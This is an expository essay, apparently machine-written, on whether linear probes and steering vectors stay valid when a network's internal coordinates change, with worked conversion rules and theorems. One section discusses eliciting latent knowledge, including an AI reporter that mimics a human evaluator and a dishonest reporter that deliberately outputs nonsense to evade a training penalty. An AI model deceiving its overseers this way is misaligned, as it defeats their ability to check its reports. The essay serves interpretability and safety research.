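# Whether linear probes and steering vectors escape the ambiguity of a network's internal coordinates

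## Why a network's internal coordinates are ambiguous, and why that might hide its knowledge

Linear probes and steering vectors are simple tools for reading and changing what a neural network computes internally. When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The list at one layer is the network's representation of the input, a vector h that has thousands of entries in a large language model. A linear probe is a function w·h + c. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant c to labelled examples so that the function's value indicates whether some concept applies to the input, such as whether a sentence is true. A steering vector v is a vector that engineers add to h while the network runs to change its behaviour.

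Linear probes and steering vectors both consist of numbers that have meaning only relative to a set of coordinates, and training may not fix those coordinates. Training adjusts a network until its outputs are good, but many internal coordinate systems can produce exactly the same outputs, so the outputs alone don't determine which direction in h carries which information. A common reply, which is at least partly right, is that this need not matter, because if a linear function can read a concept from the representation, some linear function can still read it after the space is rotated. How far the reply holds depends on which changes of coordinates training leaves open and on what the reading is for.

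### Latent variables and identifiability

Statisticians met the same difficulty with latent variables, which a model assumes but nobody observes. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) describes representations as numerical summaries that play the same role as the hidden factors in factor analysis. In its genetics example, the observations are the activity levels of many genes in a cell, and the latent variables may represent a much smaller number of biological processes. The model's decoder, f, is a function that produces the observation x from the latent vector z. The statistician observes only x and tries to infer z and f.

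Identifiability is the question of whether this can succeed even with unlimited data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of observations. This is a property of the model, so a better estimation method cannot make an unidentifiable model identifiable. In their example, a computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same coin as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, and no number of tosses can distinguish the two.

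The tosses do determine the ratio of μ to σ, however, so a weaker notion of identifiability is often more useful. A model is identifiable *up to* a class of maps if any two solutions that fit the data equally well differ only by a map in that class. Solutions connected by such maps form an equivalence class. For the coin, these maps multiply μ and σ by the same factor.

The standard example for representations involves rotation. Let z be a vector of n independent standard Gaussian variables and let R be a rotation. (Reflections work equally well; rotations and reflections together are the orthogonal maps, which keep all lengths and angles.) The density of z at a point is proportional to exp(−½‖z‖²), so it depends only on the distance from the origin, and R keeps that distance. It follows that Rz has exactly the same distribution as z. Now suppose a decoder f fits the data, with x = f(z).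 Define new latent variables z′ = Rz and a new decoder f′ = f∘R⁻¹, which first undoes the rotation and then applies f. Then

f′(z′) = f(R⁻¹Rz) = f(z) = x.

The second model makes the same assumption about its latent variables and produces the same observations with the same probabilities, but it assigns different latent values to almost every observation. In the linear case, where x = Bz plus noise, Moran and Aragam replace the factors z with Pᵀz and the matrix B with BP, for any rotation P, which leaves the product Bz unchanged. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution completely, and n observed variables have only about n²/2 distinct covariances, too few to solve for the n² entries of a mixing matrix.

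Suppose that z₁ is the brightness of an object in a picture and z₂ is its size. Rotating these coordinates by 45 degrees gives (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2. The new coordinates are still independent standard Gaussian variables, but neither is brightness or size. The pictures alone give no reason to prefer one pair over the other. Brightness is still a linear function of the new coordinates, namely their sum divided by √2, and the reply about linear readouts starts from this fact.

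The example depends on the Gaussian shape. If brightness and size instead have uniform distributions, their joint distribution fills a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns it into a diamond, so the rotation can be detected from the data. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods that use this kind of non-Gaussian structure to recover independent sources from their mixtures. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) collects the proofs for linear mixtures. If the sources are independent and non-Gaussian and the mixing matrix is invertible, the sources are identifiable up to their order, scale, sign and a constant shift. These remaining ambiguities are harmless for most purposes, since each recovered coordinate still corresponds to one source.

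### Nonlinear mixtures and the impossibility results

Non-Gaussian sources are no longer enough to recover the sources if the mixing may be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the reason to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Suppose the two observed variables are the height and weight of children. We can replace each child's weight with its percentile among children of the same height. This percentile is uniformly distributed at every height, so height and the percentile are independent components, and together they still determine weight. But we could also start from weight and use the percentile of height among children of the same weight, or start from any other smooth combination of the two measurements. Each choice gives another pair of independent components, and independence gives no reason to prefer one pair over another.

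Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized this in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998, followed by a journal article in 1999). They showed that there are always infinitely many solutions without restrictions on the mixing functions, and how to construct whole families of them. In *Publications*, his annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen calls the solution "highly non-unique" for data without temporal structure. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes the construction, which adds one variable at a time. Given m independent uniform variables, the next is the percentile of a further variable, conditional on the first m. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes a second method, which extends the Gaussian rotation to other distributions. It stretches each source until it is Gaussian, rotates the sources, and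 then undoes the stretching. This mixes the sources' values but preserves their joint distribution.

Machine learning researchers met the problem again in work on disentanglement, the search for representations in which each coordinate tracks one factor of variation, such as an object's position or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this search cannot succeed in general without labels or further assumptions. Suppose the latent vector z has a density and at least two coordinates, all independent of one another. Then infinitely many invertible maps f preserve the distribution of z but make every coordinate of f(z) depend on every coordinate of z almost everywhere. Even if a method finds a representation that matches z perfectly, an equally good model of the same data has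 f(z) as its latent variables, and relative to that model the representation is completely entangled.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. The random seed and tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They acknowledge that the theorem covers arbitrary generative models, while real data may have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit. For example, Hyvärinen and colleagues report that if each source depends enough on its own past, nonlinear ICA becomes identifiable up to the order of the coordinates and a separate increasing or decreasing warp of each one. A weaker goal is to identify only groups of coordinates. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation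 Learning*, call this block-level identifiability, meaning that each group of learned variables corresponds to one group of true variables, with any invertible mixing allowed inside the group.

These theorems are about recovering particular coordinates from unlabelled observations, not about probes. Someone who fits a probe has labels for the concept and does not care whether it occupies a single coordinate. The labels therefore provide much of the information that the impossibility results show is missing from unlabelled observations, at least for inputs that someone can label.

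### Relabelling one network and training two

Discussions of neural networks often conflate two kinds of ambiguity. The first comes from relabelling a single fixed network, by applying an invertible map to every representation vector at a layer and adjusting the surrounding weights so that the outputs stay the same. The second arises when comparing the representations of two separately trained networks that give the same outputs.

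Relabelling requires no theory of training, because one can simply write the new network down. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the recipe for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The blocks of a transformer all read from one running vector, the residual stream, and add their results to it. Let a block compute F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is the nonlinear step, and let Q be an orthogonal matrix. Replace x by Qx, W_in by W_in Qᵀ and W_out by Q W_out. The block now computes

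Q W_out σ(W_in QᵀQx) = Q F(x),

which is the old update in the new coordinates. The nonlinear step receives exactly the same numbers as before, so it does not restrict Q at all.

The normalisation steps between blocks restrict which changes of coordinates leave the network's output unchanged. RMSNorm, a common type, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which stays the same under rotation. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the entries, so it treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. Engineers can absorb these gains into the next weight matrix, and every rotation is then available. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, keeps the gains where they are and finds that in general only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates remain.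 The coordinate axes form a privileged basis when the architecture or the training process singles them out from other directions.

Sweeney randomly relabelled the internal coordinates of models from seven architectures, using only permitted relabellings. The raw output scores changed by at most about 0.0001, which is rounding error. Sign flips that LayerNorm does not permit changed the scores of GPT-2, an older language model, by more than 100.

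Relabelling a network's internal coordinates leaves its behaviour unchanged but can change measurements of its internals. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, examined a procedure that uses a language model's representations to judge whether a retrieved text contains the evidence for an answer. The procedure obtains a baseline by shuffling each coordinate separately, so the baseline depends on the choice of coordinates. Across five models, relabelling changed a median of 26 percent of the judgments. Rerunning the procedure with a new random seed and no relabelling changed none of 1,200. Alternative scores built from quantities that rotations preserve stayed the same, so a method can avoid the problem by respecting the symmetry.

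Separately trained networks raise a harder problem, because no known map connects them. For example, suppose two networks both correctly output whether a + b is even for any whole numbers a and b. The first network's middle layer holds the sum a + b, while the second's holds only whether a is even and whether b is even. A linear probe on the first network's middle layer can read whether the sum exceeds 10, but no probe can read this from the second's, because the information is missing. Relabelling cannot cause this, because an invertible map loses no information.

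Evidence from real models is less clear, partly because separately trained models rarely have exactly the same outputs. Sweeney compared models from distinct training runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, two generations of an open language model. No reordering of coordinates with sign flips matched the full representations on held-out data, and only 0.5 to 3.1 percent of coordinates had stable counterparts. A more general linear map might still connect the models' representations, since the search covered only reorderings and sign flips. Theoretical results are also mixed. Karasan cites one result that learned representations agree up to an invertible linear map, and another that models with nearly identical outputs need not be close to such agreement.

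### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

The ambiguity matters for AI safety because people may need to learn things from a network that its outputs do not reveal. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an AI system that operates a vault containing a diamond, using sensors and actuators. Its core is a network, the predictor, that takes camera images and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people, but some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond *because* someone is about to tamper with the camera, then the tampering must figure somewhere in its internal computation, and in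 that sense the predictor "knows" about it.

The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an additional part that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply correct answers only in cases they understand, and two different reporters would give identical answers in all of those cases. The direct translator translates what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when a person would be fooled, which is when the answer matters. Both reporters have the same loss on the training data, so the data give no reason to expect training to produce the direct translator rather than the human simulator.

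Better labels only partly help. Christiano and colleagues consider having a human operator stage the tampering, so that the labels come from someone who knows what happened. A reporter that simulates a more careful human observer would still fit those labels, but it would miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since formally proved part of this. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the answer that the system's own model of the world makes most probable. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and the training strategy does not distinguish between systems that perform equally well in training. Training may then produce a system that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly. In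 one of their examples, a system learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct, and later meets code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem covers training strategies that depend only on behaviour, so looking inside the network is a natural way around it.

Interpreting a network's internals is harder when its ontology, the set of concepts in which it models the world, differs from ours. A person may think of the diamond's location as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", while the predictor may have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. Translation is fairly easy in this case, because a person can search the points for the diamond and check which human description fits. Christiano and colleagues worry most about cases where the predictor's variables do not correspond to any concept a person would recognise. The longer the translation,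 the less reason there is to expect training to find it. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system share the same variables, so their negative result arises even without this difficulty.

Ambiguous coordinates are a particular problem for the direct translator, the honest reporter, because its answers depend on them. Christiano and colleagues compare it to a dictionary. To find out whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether the 38th and 187th internal variables are equal, and many changes to the predictor's internals would turn its answers into gibberish. The human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it still works when the internals change. Christiano and colleagues considered using this difference by penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. But a dishonest reporter could memorise what its own predictor looks like and deliberately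 give nonsense answers when attached to any other.

### The argument from linear readouts

A linear probe is about the simplest possible reporter, and the reply to the worry about coordinates depends on that simplicity. The argument has the following premises.

1. A network's outputs leave the coordinates of its representation undetermined.
2. Reading a concept from the representation needs only a linear readout.
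3. Linear readouts survive the changes of coordinates that training actually leaves open.
4. The readout that one finds is what the model knows.

The conclusion is that the ambiguity of the coordinates does not block the elicitation of latent knowledge.

The premise about outputs states the worry itself, and relabelling is enough to establish it. The reply needs all three of the other premises. The premise that a linear readout suffices is an empirical assumption about how networks store concepts. It somewhat resembles a proposal that Christiano and colleagues discuss, which is to penalise complicated reporters because a human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a dictionary. They rejected the proposal as a general solution because the dictionary may become the longer of the two when the predictor is large enough. The premise about survival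 holds easily for rotations but may fail for maps that bend the space, so whether it is true depends on which maps are allowed. The last premise is open to doubt because a probe could read a concept with perfect accuracy on every labelled example and still be a human simulator. If a network represents what an observer would believe along one direction and what is true along another, labels from cases where the two agree don't show which direction the probe has found.

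Saying that a probe "survives" a change of coordinates can mean at least three things. The weakest is *existence*, which means that some linear probe still gives the old scores after the change. *Learnability* also requires that the same fitting procedure, run on the same labelled examples, finds such a probe. A probe can exist without being learnable. For example, most fitting procedures penalise large weights, so they may miss the probe if the change shrinks the relevant direction and the probe needs larger weights to give the same scores. *Reuse* means that the old probe works in the new coordinates without refitting or conversion.

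A company that monitors one network and has labelled examples can refit its probe after every update, so it needs only learnability. Someone who downloads a steering vector made for another copy of the model relies on reuse, which can break even under a relabelling that leaves the network's function unchanged. In an example from Sweeney, two networks compute exactly the same function, but coordinate 17 of one is minus coordinate 203 of the other. A steering vector that adds to coordinate 17 in the first network must therefore subtract from coordinate 203 in the second to have the same effect.

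## How probes and steering vectors change when the coordinates change

The relabelling that turns coordinate 17 of one network into minus coordinate 203 of another is a simple case of an affine change of coordinates. An affine change replaces every representation vector h with

h′ = Ah + b,

where A is an invertible matrix and b is a fixed shift. Rotations and stretches are affine too, and some parts of a transformer allow any invertible A. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text. Only the product of two of its weight matrices affects the output, so one can insert A and its inverse between them without changing what the head does.

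### The conversion rules

To convert a probe, solve the formula for the old representation, h = A⁻¹(h′ − b), and substitute this into the old score:

w·h + c = w·A⁻¹(h′ − b) + c = (A⁻ᵀw)·h′ + c − (A⁻ᵀw)·b,

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The right-hand side is a linear probe on h′, with weights and constant

w′ = A⁻ᵀw and c′ = c − w′·b.

The new probe gives each input the same score as the old one did. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) derive the same correction to the constant by appending a 1 to every representation vector, which makes the shift part of a larger matrix.

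A steering vector moves the representation from h to h + v. In the new coordinates, the end point is A(h + v) + b = h′ + Av, so the rule is

v′ = Av.

The shift b drops out because a steering vector is the difference between two points, and a shift moves both points equally.

Adding v changes the probe's score by w·v. The two rules together leave this number alone:

w′·v′ = (A⁻ᵀw)·(Av) = w·A⁻¹Av = w·v.

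A network's weights follow the same rules. In a network without normalisation steps, the recipe for rotating the residual stream extends to any invertible A. A block's input matrix becomes W_in A⁻¹, and its output matrix becomes A W_out. The rows of W_in are linear readouts of the representation and change as probes do, while the columns of W_out are vectors that the block adds to the representation and change as steering vectors do.

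### A worked example

Let A have rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and let b and c be zero. The new coordinates are h′₁ = 2h₁ + h₂ and h′₂ = h₂. The inverse transpose A⁻ᵀ has rows (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1).

| Quantity | Rule | Old coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation h | Ah | (3, 1) | (7, 1) |
| Probe weights w | A⁻ᵀw | (1, −1) | (0.5, −1.5) |
| Steering vector v | Av | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
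| Score w·h | stays the same | 2 | 2 |
| Effect of steering w·v | stays the same | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine between w and v | changes | 0.71 | 0.32 |

Applying the old weights (1, −1) to the new representation (7, 1) gives a score of 6 instead of 2. A safety monitor that raises an alarm above 4 would then raise a false alarm. Adding the old steering vector (1, 0) to the new representation raises the correct score by only 0.5, half the intended effect. If the change of coordinates also includes a shift b = (1, 0), the new representation is (8, 1). The converted weights alone then give 2.5, and adding the constant c′ = −0.5 brings the score back to 2.

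The cosine between w and v is w·v divided by the product of their lengths. It falls because w·v stays at 1 while the length of w grows from 1.41 to 1.58 and that of v from 1 to 2. Cosines between two probes change as well. The probes (1, −1) and (1, 1) are perpendicular in the old coordinates, but after conversion they are (0.5, −1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), with a cosine of −0.45. A finding that a model represents two concepts in perpendicular directions is therefore partly a finding about the coordinates, unless there is an independent reason to prefer them.

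### What stays invariant

The family of all linear probes is invariant, or closed, under affine changes of coordinates. If f is a linear probe and g is an affine change of coordinates, then f∘g⁻¹, the probe that first undoes the change and then applies f, is also linear. People sometimes say that linear probes themselves are invariant under affine maps, but this is loose, because the weights (1, −1) had to become (0.5, −1.5) for the score to stay the same.

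After an invertible linear change of coordinates, an equivalent linear probe still exists, but the old weights no longer work. Whether training finds the equivalent probe also depends on the fitting procedure, and common procedures are affected differently by rotations and by stretches.

Many narrower families are not closed. One is the family of probes that read a single coordinate, which a researcher uses when looking for one neuron that tracks a concept. In the example, the probe (1, 0) becomes (0.5, −0.5), so the search would succeed in the old coordinates and fail in the new ones, although the network holds the same information in both. A family that caps the length of the weights is not closed either. With a cap of 1.5, it contains w but not w′. Lee and Kondor argue for closure because, without it, a property can look accessible in one coordinate system and inaccessible in another.

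Closure also implies that no affine change can make a concept linearly readable if it wasn't before. Lee and Kondor tested one such concept, whether two inputs a and b, each either −1 or +1, are equal. They embedded the inputs in a 64-dimensional space with a random affine map. Linear probes stayed at chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.501. Quadratic probes, which can use the product ab, scored 1.000, and further affine changes did not lower their accuracy.

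### Probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object

In any one coordinate system, a probe's weights and a steering vector are both lists of n numbers, and engineers often add a probe's weights to the representation as a steering vector. The effect of doing this depends on the coordinates, because probe weights and steering vectors convert by different rules. When the coordinates change, the numbers (1, −1) become (0.5, −1.5) if they are probe weights, but A(1, −1) = (1, −1) if they are a steering vector.

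Suppose two engineers work on the same network, one in each coordinate system, and both steer by adding the weights of the same probe to the representation. The first adds (1, −1). The second adds (0.5, −1.5), which is (1, −1.5) in the first engineer's coordinates. The same procedure therefore produces two different interventions, and neither coordinate system is more correct than the other.

A probe divides the space into parallel sheets, each containing the points with the same score. A steering vector v is an arrow, and w·v measures how many sheets it crosses. Stretching the space can change the angle between the arrow and the sheets, but not the number of crossings. The weights w point at right angles to the sheets, and stretching doesn't generally preserve right angles.

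This distinction is standard in other fields. *Revisiting the radio interferometer measurement equation. IV. A generalized tensor formalism* (2011), a radio astronomy paper, uses the textbook terms "vector" for the arrow and "covector" for the linear function, and their components change in opposite ways. The two rules agree for every vector only if A⁻ᵀ = A, which means that A is orthogonal (AᵀA = I). If A combines a rotation with a uniform stretch, the two rules still give the same direction, but one lengthens the vector and the other shortens it.

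Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe to a representation a "basic type mismatch", valid only if the geometry is Euclidean. They propose a remedy for the final layer of a language model, where each possible next token has an output vector and the representation's dot products with these vectors determine the tokens' probabilities. They average the output vectors, weighted by these probabilities, add the probe's weights to the average, and find the representation that would produce the new average. This addition makes sense in any coordinates because output vectors, like probes, are linear readouts, so both change in the same way when the coordinates change.

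Park and colleagues also prove that, among all representations that reach a given probe score, any that changes the next-token distribution least, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution, lies on the path their procedure follows. In one test, they steered a Gemma model from base verbs such as "maintain" towards third-person forms such as "maintains". Simply adding the probe's weights moved much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, while their method moved it directly between the verb forms.

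The spread of the data offers another way to turn a probe into a steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare two directions that researchers compute from labelled examples. The mean difference is the average representation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones, and it is a common steering vector. The Fisher discriminant is a probe that adjusts the mean difference for how widely the examples of each class spread in each direction. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations and w is the discriminant, then Σw points along the mean difference. A change of coordinates turns Σ into AΣAᵀ, so

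Σ′w′ = AΣAᵀA⁻ᵀw = A(Σw),

which is the rule for a steering vector. The covariance matrix therefore supplies what the weights alone lack. It depends on the inputs, however, so a different set of texts may give a different steering vector for the same probe.

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether the choice of rule matters in practice. They used neutral text to fit affine maps between the representations of three language models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Since the models have different widths, these maps have no inverses, and each pair of models needs a separate map in each direction. They transferred a steering vector v with the forward map M, as Mv, and a probe with the transpose of the reverse map, which takes the place of A⁻ᵀ. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) had used the same two rules to move probes and steering vectors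 between models of different sizes.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. They tested twelve combinations of source model, target model and concept, where the concept was either truthfulness or sentiment. Probes that followed the correct rule kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Probes that followed the steering rule failed in all four combinations with Gemma as the target, keeping between −10 and 17 percent. In the other eight they kept 62 to 87 percent, so the wrong rule can go unnoticed in some models.

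Steering vectors showed the reverse pattern, with the steering rule working better in all twelve combinations, though sometimes only slightly. Gemma's mean differences had 62 to 81 percent of the effect of the target's own when mapped by the steering rule, and almost no effect when mapped by the probe rule. The worst failures all involve Gemma, so they are evidence from one model, not eight independent cases. As a control, Sadeghi and Becker restricted the map to be orthogonal, which makes the two rules give the same vector. Probes then did about as well in ten of the twelve combinations as they had under the correct rule for a general map.

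### Which families of probes are closed

The families of linear and quadratic probes are both closed under affine changes of coordinates. Lee and Kondor asked which other families are too. They chose affine maps because, under mild conditions, they prove that an affine map relates the final-layer representations of any two networks with identical output scores.

Their theorem is about spaces of continuous functions that map a representation to one number. A space is a set that contains all sums and multiples of its members. It is finite-dimensional if all its members can be built this way from one finite list of functions. For example, all linear probes on n coordinates can be built from the n coordinates and the constant 1. By the theorem, if a finite-dimensional space is closed under all affine maps and contains a nonzero function, it consists of exactly the polynomials up to some degree.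 Degree 0 gives the constants, degree 1 the linear probes, and degree 2 the full quadratic probes.

The proof uses the different kinds of affine map one after another.

1. Shifts come first. If f is in the space, then so is f(x + s) − f(x), divided by the size of the shift s. Letting s shrink to zero shows that the space also contains the derivatives of f.
2. A finite-dimensional space that contains all its derivatives can hold only polynomials, exponentials, sines and cosines, and products of these.
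3. Stretches eliminate everything but the polynomials. Stretching x by a factor t turns eˣ into eᵗˣ, and different values of t give infinitely many functions, none of which is a combination of the others. A finite-dimensional space has no room for them.
4. Maps that mix the coordinates fill in the rest. Replacing x₁ with x₁ + sx₂ turns x₁² into x₁² + 2sx₁x₂ + s²x₂², and combining the results for several values of s isolates x₁x₂ and x₂². One polynomial of degree 2 thus brings in all the others of that degree, and differentiation brings in the lower degrees.

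Closure alone is not enough, because the space of all continuous functions is also closed. A probe from that space could compute almost anything from the representation, so its success might reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network had already computed. Lee and Kondor require finite dimension to exclude such probes and keep the family shallow. The family must still be closed, because any finite list of functions spans a finite-dimensional space, even if the functions depend heavily on the choice of coordinates.

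But finite dimension is only a rough measure of simplicity. A full quadratic probe on a model with 5,120 coordinates has more than 13 million coefficients. The theorem also leaves out families that are not vector spaces. For example, a neural network with ten hidden units stays in its family under any affine change of coordinates, because its first layer can absorb both the matrix and the shift. But the sum of two such networks generally needs twenty hidden units, so the theorem does not apply to this family. Linear probes are the simplest non-constant family in the theorem's list, which is a good reason to use them, but they are not the only stable choice.

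The theorem does exclude one common way to simplify a quadratic probe, which is to keep only a few monomials, terms such as h₁² or h₁h₂. In the worked example, h₁ equals (h′₁ − h′₂)/2, so the single monomial h₁² becomes

(h′₁² − 2h′₁h′₂ + h′₂²)/4,

which has three. Lee and Kondor checked the consequences on synthetic data with 64 coordinates, where the target was a product of two linear functions plus a third linear function and some noise. They fitted a full quadratic probe and a sparse one, limited to the 50 monomials that correlated best with the target. They then applied 20 random affine changes in each of five runs, without retraining either probe.

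The algebra guarantees that the full quadratic converts exactly, and the converted probe reproduced its old scores to within rounding error (1.14 × 10⁻¹¹). The sparse probe had to keep its original 50 monomials, although its converted form needs many more. Its R² therefore fell to −18.3, meaning its squared error was about 19 times that of always guessing the average. If it could use all the quadratic terms, it too would convert exactly.

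A quadratic probe can be simple without depending on the coordinates in this way. Lee and Kondor recommend a sum of a few products of linear functions. Each factor converts by the rule for linear probes, so the number of products stays the same, and h₁² becomes the square of (h′₁ − h′₂)/2. They fitted probes to predict a rectangle's area, with its width and height embedded in 64 coordinates, then moved the probes between four affinely equivalent versions of the space. The sums of products had an R² of 0.991 both before and after the move. Linear probes had 0.853 both times, since converting a linear probe leaves its predictions, including the errors, unchanged. Sparse quadratic probes fell from 0.915 to below zero.

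## Rotations: the readout survives but has to be rotated too

When an orthogonal map R rotates the activations, probe weights w become Rw, the probe's constant stays the same, and a steering vector v becomes Rv. Many common fitting procedures find the rotated probe when they are rerun on the same labelled examples. Whether the old probe still works without conversion depends mostly on how far R turns the direction it reads.

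### Fitting procedures that find the rotated probe

A common way to fit a probe is logistic regression with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Given representations hᵢ with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, it chooses the w and c that minimise

L(w, c) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + c))) + λ‖w‖²,

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a procedure rotationally invariant if rotating the training and test examples together leaves its predictions unchanged. His proof that penalised logistic regression has this property is short.

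1. Let L′ be the same loss, computed on the rotated examples Rhᵢ.
2. Rotations preserve dot products and lengths, so Rw·Rhᵢ = w·hᵢ and ‖Rw‖ = ‖w‖. It follows that L′(Rw, c) = L(w, c) for every w and c.
3. If both labels occur, L has exactly one minimum, (ŵ, ĉ). The only minimum of L′ is then (Rŵ, ĉ).
4. The new probe gives a rotated input the score Rŵ·Rh + ĉ = ŵ·h + ĉ, which is the old score.

The proof uses only dot products and lengths, so the same reasoning covers many other procedures. A maximum-margin classifier chooses the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, and rotations preserve distances. The mean of a set of rotated vectors is the rotated mean, so the difference between two class means rotates as well. Stopping gradient descent early makes no difference if it starts from zero, since every training step rotates with the data. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in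 *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, extend the result to neural networks whose first layer is fully connected and starts from random Gaussian weights. The predictions of these networks vary from run to run, but the rotation does not change their distribution.

### Procedures that depend on the axes

Some procedures treat the coordinate axes differently from other directions. For example, penalizing the sum of a probe's absolute weights, instead of their squared length, sets many weights to exactly zero. Suppose a concept lies along one coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional representation, so that a single weight of 1 reads it. After a random rotation, the same readout needs 4,096 weights with a typical size of 1/64. Its squared length is still 1, but the sum of its absolute weights rises from 1 to about 51. At the same penalty strength, the fit will usually produce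 a different probe.

A search for a single neuron does even worse. The largest of the 4,096 weights is typically about 0.06, so if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best single neuron correlates with the original readout at only about 0.06.

Standardising is easier to overlook. Many researchers divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a penalised probe, which makes the procedure depend on the axes. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 100 and 1, and the concept lies along the second. Standardising gives both a standard deviation of 1. But if we first rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, both have a standard deviation of about 71, so standardising shrinks every direction equally. The standard deviation along the concept's direction is then only 1/71, so the probe needs a weight vector 71 times as long to produce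 the same scores, and the squared-length penalty is 5,000 times as large. Ng notes a similar exception for principal component analysis, which is rotation-invariant unless the user first rescales each coordinate to the same variance.

### The cost of rotation invariance

A rotation-invariant procedure performs equally well on every rotated version of a problem, so it cannot take advantage of a concept that depends on only a few coordinates. Ng proves that for any such procedure there is a problem with one relevant coordinate out of n where the number of training examples needed grows at least in proportion to n. With the penalty on absolute weights, it needs to grow only with the logarithm of n. He also compared this penalty with the squared-length penalty on simulated data with 100 training examples. When only one of 1,000 coordinates was relevant, the absolute-weight penalty still gave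 a very low error, while the squared-length penalty came close to guessing.

*Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning* (2012) argues that Ng's lower bound doesn't cover penalised fits, because it assumes a procedure that ignores the scale of the inputs. But the paper also proves that fitting with the squared-length penalty requires a number of examples proportional to n for a broad class of distributions with independent coordinates, so Ng's conclusion still holds for this penalty.

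More data does not necessarily close the gap. Warmuth and colleagues studied labels equal to one coordinate plus noise, with more examples than coordinates. If the noise is as large as the signal and there are ten examples per coordinate, every rotation-invariant procedure has an expected squared error of at least about 0.09, where always guessing zero has an error of 1. This bound barely changes as the number of coordinates, n, grows, while the error of some other procedures shrinks roughly as (log n)/n. They also tested image classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, after adding as many random pixels as there were real ones. A standard network's accuracy fell from 85 to 71 percent. A network that represented each input weight as a product of two trained numbers, which breaks the rotational symmetry, stayed at 85 percent.

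The closest result to ordinary probing is in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which analyses logistic regression with yes-or-no labels. If k of n coordinates matter and there are m examples, rotation-invariant procedures have an excess loss of at least order n/m, while the product-of-weights method achieves order (k log n)/m. For five relevant coordinates out of 4,096, the first figure is about 100 times the second, ignoring constants. This ratio is only a rough guide to probes, because the theorem assumes inputs that vary equally in all directions, and real representations do not. The comparison also matters only if the concept lies along a few axes.

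### Special axes in trained networks

The residual stream of a trained transformer has statistically unusual axes. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes had extreme values. To measure this without choosing a cutoff, they treated the entries of one activation vector as a sample and computed its kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher for distributions with heavier tails. If the network stored its features in random directions, the kurtosis should be close to 3. It was far higher, and it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

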